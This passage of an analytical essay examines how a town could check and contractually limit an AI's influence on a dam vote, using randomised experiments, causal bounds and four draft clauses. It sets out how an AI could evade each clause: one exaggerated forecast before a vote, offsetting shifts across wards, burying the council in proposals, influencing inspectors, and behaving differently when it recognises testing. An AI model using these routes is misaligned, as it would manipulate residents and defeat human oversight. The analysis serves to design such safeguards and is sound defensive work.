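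ARIA, the British agency that funded davidad's programme, has also narrowed its plans. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the AI capabilities the full scheme needed, because it now expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of them soon and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity, and davidad has become its technical advisor. These tools might well help protect the town's computers, but a certificate about its voters would need a model of those voters, which nobody has.

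### How many voters an experiment needs

The town can learn how a wording affects its residents without modelling them. Its message office can send each of two wordings to a randomly chosen group of residents, poll both groups, and compare the results.

The number of residents it needs depends on how often it is willing to be wrong. Researchers often use a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. A vote that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 40% or 60%. With n residents in each group, the difference between the two groups' shares of "yes" votes has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(0.48/n).

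An observed difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away. This gives

$$0.20 = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.48}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.48}{0.20^2} \approx 94.1$$

The town therefore needs to survey only 95 residents in each group. One such test would fail to detect an AI that used the alarming wording one time in five, but three independent tests would all fail less than 1% of the time.

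Smaller effects are harder to detect because halving the difference quadruples the number of residents needed. The town would need about 39,000 residents in each group to distinguish 49.5% from 50.5%. Even if all ten thousand residents took part, a shift would have to be at least 2.8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. An AI could therefore decide a close vote with a one-point shift that the town would usually miss.

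These figures assume that residents decide independently. Beretta (2026) explains in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that every observation then contributes equally to the estimate. But neighbours talk to each other, so their votes may be correlated. Suppose the office assigns wordings by street, each street has 50 residents, and the correlation between two neighbours' votes is 0.1. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, to 561 residents in each group, or about a dozen streets. If everyone in town held the same opinion, the whole town would count as a single voter, and the experiment would need 95 such towns in each group.

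Conversations between the two groups can hide the effect of the wording. If residents who heard the alarming wording frighten friends who heard the plain one, and those friends calm them down, both groups might end up with 50% support. The experiment would show no difference, even though sending the whole town one wording rather than the other would still shift the vote by 20 points. Adding more residents to the experiment wouldn't fix this. The town could compare itself with similar towns that have little contact with it, but if the AI's messages reach all of humanity, there is no separate group left to compare.

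### Whose votes changed

Even a perfect experiment that measured only votes would not show how many people the wording influenced. The 20-point difference is a net figure, because the alarming wording may turn some residents towards the dam and others, perhaps annoyed by its tone, against it.

Each resident belongs to one of four groups: those who vote yes after either wording, those who vote no after either, those who vote yes only after the alarming wording, and those who vote yes only after the plain one. The alarming wording turns the third group towards the dam and the fourth against it. Let t and b be the shares of residents in those two groups. The yes vote is 20 points higher after the alarming wording, so t = b + 20%. The smallest possible b is zero, so t is at least 20%. Everyone in the fourth group votes yes after the plain wording, which gets only 40% of the vote, so b is at most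 40% and t is at most 60%.

All three towns in this table would give exactly the same experimental results:

| Share of residents | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes after either wording | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Vote no after either wording | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Turned towards the dam by the alarming wording | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Turned against the dam by the alarming wording | 0% | 20% | 40% |
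| Yes votes after the alarming wording | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Yes votes after the plain wording | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula:

$$\max\{0,\;P(\text{yes}_{\text{alarming}})-P(\text{yes}_{\text{plain}})\}\;\le\; t\;\le\;\min\{P(\text{yes}_{\text{alarming}}),\;P(\text{no}_{\text{plain}})\}$$

Here, each subscript is the wording that everybody receives. The lower limit on t is 0.60 − 0.40 = 20% and the upper limit is 60%. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions or data. If the town can assume that the alarming wording turns nobody against the dam, then t is exactly 20%.

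The width of the range would matter if the agreement promised compensation to people the AI influenced. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a party responsible when exposure to something more than doubled the frequency of a harm. If people were exposed at random, an increase that large shows that the exposure more likely than not caused any given case. The alarming wording triples the share of alarmed residents, from 20% to 60%, so at least two thirds of the alarmed residents would have stayed calm after the plain wording. But it increases yes votes by a factor of 1.5, which shows only that it changed at least one third of them. The town could therefore show that the AI probably frightened a particular alarmed resident, but not that it probably changed a particular yes vote.

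The town can narrow the range by combining the experiment with records of the AI's choices. Suppose the AI decides who hears which wording, and 80% of residents vote for the dam. According to the experiment, only 40% would have voted yes if everyone had heard the plain wording. At least 40% of residents therefore voted yes because they heard the alarming one, which doubles the lower limit. If the town has run the experiment, an AI that targets the people most likely to respond gives it evidence of that influence.

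It also helps to know how the wording affects votes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of causes to rule out some explanations of the data, which narrows the limits. In the dam vote, the wording affects votes only through alarm. If the alarming wording also calms nobody, it changes the alarm of exactly 40% of residents, so it can turn at most 40% towards the dam. The town would have to establish both facts itself, because the AI would benefit from a misleading diagram.

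Estimating the limits takes more people than detecting an effect. With 95 residents in each group, the lower limit is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, and reducing this to 5 points takes 738 in each group. The upper limit is the smaller of two quantities, which are both 60% here. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual formula for random error can fail when the two quantities are tied, and provides a method that still works.

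More data of the same kind would make the limits more precise but would never show where the true share lies between them. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result for robots. Records of outcomes determine the average effect of switching from one action to another, but not how often the switch does harm.

### Inferring motives from conduct

An experiment shows what effect a message has, but not why the AI sent it or what the AI would do in a different situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much of this an outsider can infer, starting with assumptions that favour the outsider. It assumes that the AI behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, and that it always chooses the best decision according to that model. It also assumes that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions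 where the outsider has watched it, and that the outsider has seen it try every decision at least occasionally and knows how each one scored.

Even then, the AI's conduct may reveal very little about what it would do in new conditions. In the main example from Bellot and colleagues' paper, an AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its records show how patients respond to each. Some patients then take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit the records equally well but predict different results for these patients. Under one, A helps 80% of them and B helps 20%. Under the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The AI could have learned either model, so nobody can predict from its past conduct which treatment it would choose for these patients.

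The paper's central theorem specifies when an outsider can rule out a decision. Let z be a condition that someone will impose in future, such as a close vote, and suppose the AI's score is either high or low. If the AI has no other information when it decides, and its only choices are the two wordings, the outsider can rule out the alarming wording exactly when

$$P_{\text{plain}}(z \text{ and high score}) + P_{\text{alarming}}(z \text{ and low score}) > 1$$

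Each probability comes from past cases in which the AI used that wording. Suppose 80% of plain forecasts came with a close vote and a high score, and 60% of alarming ones came with a close vote and a low score. The sum is 1.4, so the AI wouldn't choose the alarming wording if every vote were close. But neither probability can exceed the share of past votes that were close under that wording. If this share was 40% for both wordings, the sum can't exceed 0.8, so the town can't rule anything out.

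The town can therefore predict the AI's behavior only under conditions that were common when the town watched it. The town most wants to know what the AI does when nobody is checking, but its records contain no such cases.

Bellot and colleagues also show that if the AI learns that part of its environment has changed, but the nature of the change is unknown, nobody can rule out any decision it might make. Watching the AI in several environments does narrow the possibilities, so the town should vary the size, subject and stakes of the votes where it observes the AI. But an outsider can't learn from behavior alone whether the AI believes its decision would serve a resident equally well if she belonged to another group. No record of its behavior can rule out that the AI considers its decisions perfectly fair, or show that it considers them even nearly fair.

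These results still assume that the outsider knows what the AI is trying to achieve. In training, an AI may have acquired a different goal that happened to produce good scores. Unless the outsider knows how this hidden goal relates to the official score, the AI's past conduct gives no information about its choices in new conditions. Developers and outside testers have also reported that recent language models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, which can change how they behave. The town would therefore be unwise to accept a clause that it could enforce only by proving what the AI wanted.

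### Only listed channels

The town could turn the definitions into four clauses, which we can test against an AI that keeps to the words of each and still tries to get its dam. The first draft comes from computer security:

> The AI may affect the protected domain only through the channels in the annex, and the town operates every one of them.

Inspectors can read the message office's records, but these don't cover newspapers or other unlisted channels. They could test for such channels statistically. If there are none, the AI's other actions should not help predict how residents behave once the inspectors know everything that came through the office. Beretta explains that the data needed for such a test can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, because the test has to compare cases that match on every one. If inspectors describe the office's notices with 20 yes-or-no features,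 there are more than a million possible combinations, so most will never occur in the town's records.

An AI can obey the clause and still send an alarming forecast through the office. Even if the office accepts only a daily figure for the probability of a severe storm, the AI could report 45% when it believes the probability is 30%. If it did this regularly, the town would have an 80% chance of detecting it after about 83 such forecasts, because storms would follow only 30% of them. But if the AI reports honestly for years and exaggerates once, the day before the dam vote, the town has only one day's weather as evidence.

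### No reward for changing opinions

The second draft applies the theory of incentives:

> Nobody may reward the AI, in training or in use, for any quantity that residents' opinions can affect.

For a simple system, the town could ask for a proof. If the AI's score comes only from automatic rain gauges, engineers may be able to show that no data about residents ever reaches the program that calculates it. This is noninterference, with residents as the outsiders. Inspectors would also need to know that the AI in service came from this training and that nobody has trained it further elsewhere. Only the developer or the AI may have that information.

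Taken literally, the clause forbids almost every useful job. Residents' opinions affect how they drive, what they buy and whether they see a doctor, so nobody could reward the AI for safer roads or better health. The parties would probably limit the clause to opinions about public decisions. An AI rewarded for increasing sales of building materials could then frighten people about their houses, even though its reward doesn't depend on their views on the dam.

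An AI that already wants the dam also complies, as does one that sends the alarming wording only because it is shorter.

### No covert influence beyond a baseline

The third draft sets a limit on effects:

> The AI may not move support for a proposal more than 3 points from the agreed plain forecast through anything it sends or withholds, unless it announces the effect in advance.

This clause doesn't depend on the AI's motives, and the message office can test it by experiment. Withholding the forecast counts as a breach, because the dam then gets 55% instead of 40%. The 3-point limit is less strict in practice, because random error makes small breaches hard to prove. Even if all ten thousand residents took part and decided independently, the true shift would have to be about 6 points for the town to have an 80% chance of showing that it was more than 3.

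The limit should apply to the combined effect of everything the AI does before a vote, since small shifts add up. The AI could also exploit the word "announces" by describing every effect in a document that nobody has time to read.

A limit on how far the AI can move average support can also miss a change in the result. Suppose the town has three wards of equal size, and the dam needs a majority in two of them. After the plain forecast, support would be 48% in two wards and 54% in the third. The AI sends different messages to each ward, which raise support to 51% in the first two and reduce it to 48% in the third. Support across the town is still 50%, but the dam now wins. Drafters would have to apply the limit to every group whose vote is counted separately.

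### No loss of the power to decide

The last draft protects what the town can do:

> The AI must not stop the town's decisions from taking effect or leave the town unable to make and carry out decisions without it.

The town can gather most of the evidence itself. People can see whether the council's orders are carried out and can recount paper ballots. To check whether it has become dependent on the AI, the town could hold a drill in which it runs its power station, courts and elections for a week without it. The town should choose the date at random and keep it secret, or the AI could prepare by filling the warehouses and servicing the turbines the week before. The drill also has to include unusual problems, since a town that can run its power station for a normal week may still need the AI after a flood.

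An AI can respect every decision people make and still control what they decide, as it does with the alarming wording. It could also send the council four hundred excellent proposals a month, so that the council never has time to discuss alternatives to the dam. The council would be free to ignore all the proposals, and each might be worth reading.

### Using the clauses together

Several of these gaps close when the clauses apply together. The channel clause permits an alarming forecast sent through the message office, but the baseline clause counts its 20-point effect as a breach. The baseline clause depends on the channel clause, because the office can randomly vary only the messages that pass through it. The baseline clause could miss the AI altering the vote count, since that may not change anyone's support for the dam. The channel and power clauses both forbid altering the count, and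 the paper ballots provide the evidence.

The reward clause is the hardest to check, but it would help with the others, because an AI that gains nothing from the dam has less reason to search them for loopholes. The other clauses still apply if training has given the AI the wrong goal anyway, or if it causes harm by accident.

| Clause | Exactness | Evidence needed | Chief loophole | Dependence on the AI's honesty |
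|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed channels | High for computers, lower for a town | Records from the gate and a search for other routes | Misleading content in a permitted form | Low at the gate, high elsewhere |
| No reward for changing opinions | High once the parties agree on the causal diagram | Complete records of training and later rewards | Goals that differ from the reward, and accidental effects | High, unless inspectors control the training |
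| No covert influence beyond a baseline | Fairly high for votes, low for what counts as "announced" | Randomised comparisons | Small or offsetting shifts | Low for average effects, high for effects on individuals |
| No loss of the power to decide | Moderate | The results of decisions, and drills without the AI | Control over what people choose | Low while the town can still act alone |

Even the combination can't reliably catch one false forecast just before a vote. The town could reduce the damage by buying its own weather instruments, or by waiting a month before it acts on any decision that is hard to reverse. Slow, open persuasion is harder to address. If the AI announces every message and spends twenty years leading residents to favor dams, it may comply with all four clauses. By then, nobody will know what the town would have wanted without the AI's influence.

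The clauses also rely on inspectors whom the AI hasn't influenced. An officer who runs the gate, chooses the wordings for experiments and reads the results would be a more valuable target than any voter. The town could divide these jobs among people chosen by lot, replace them often and keep their names from the AI. It should also avoid analysing the results with software that the AI wrote, unless it can check the calculations independently.
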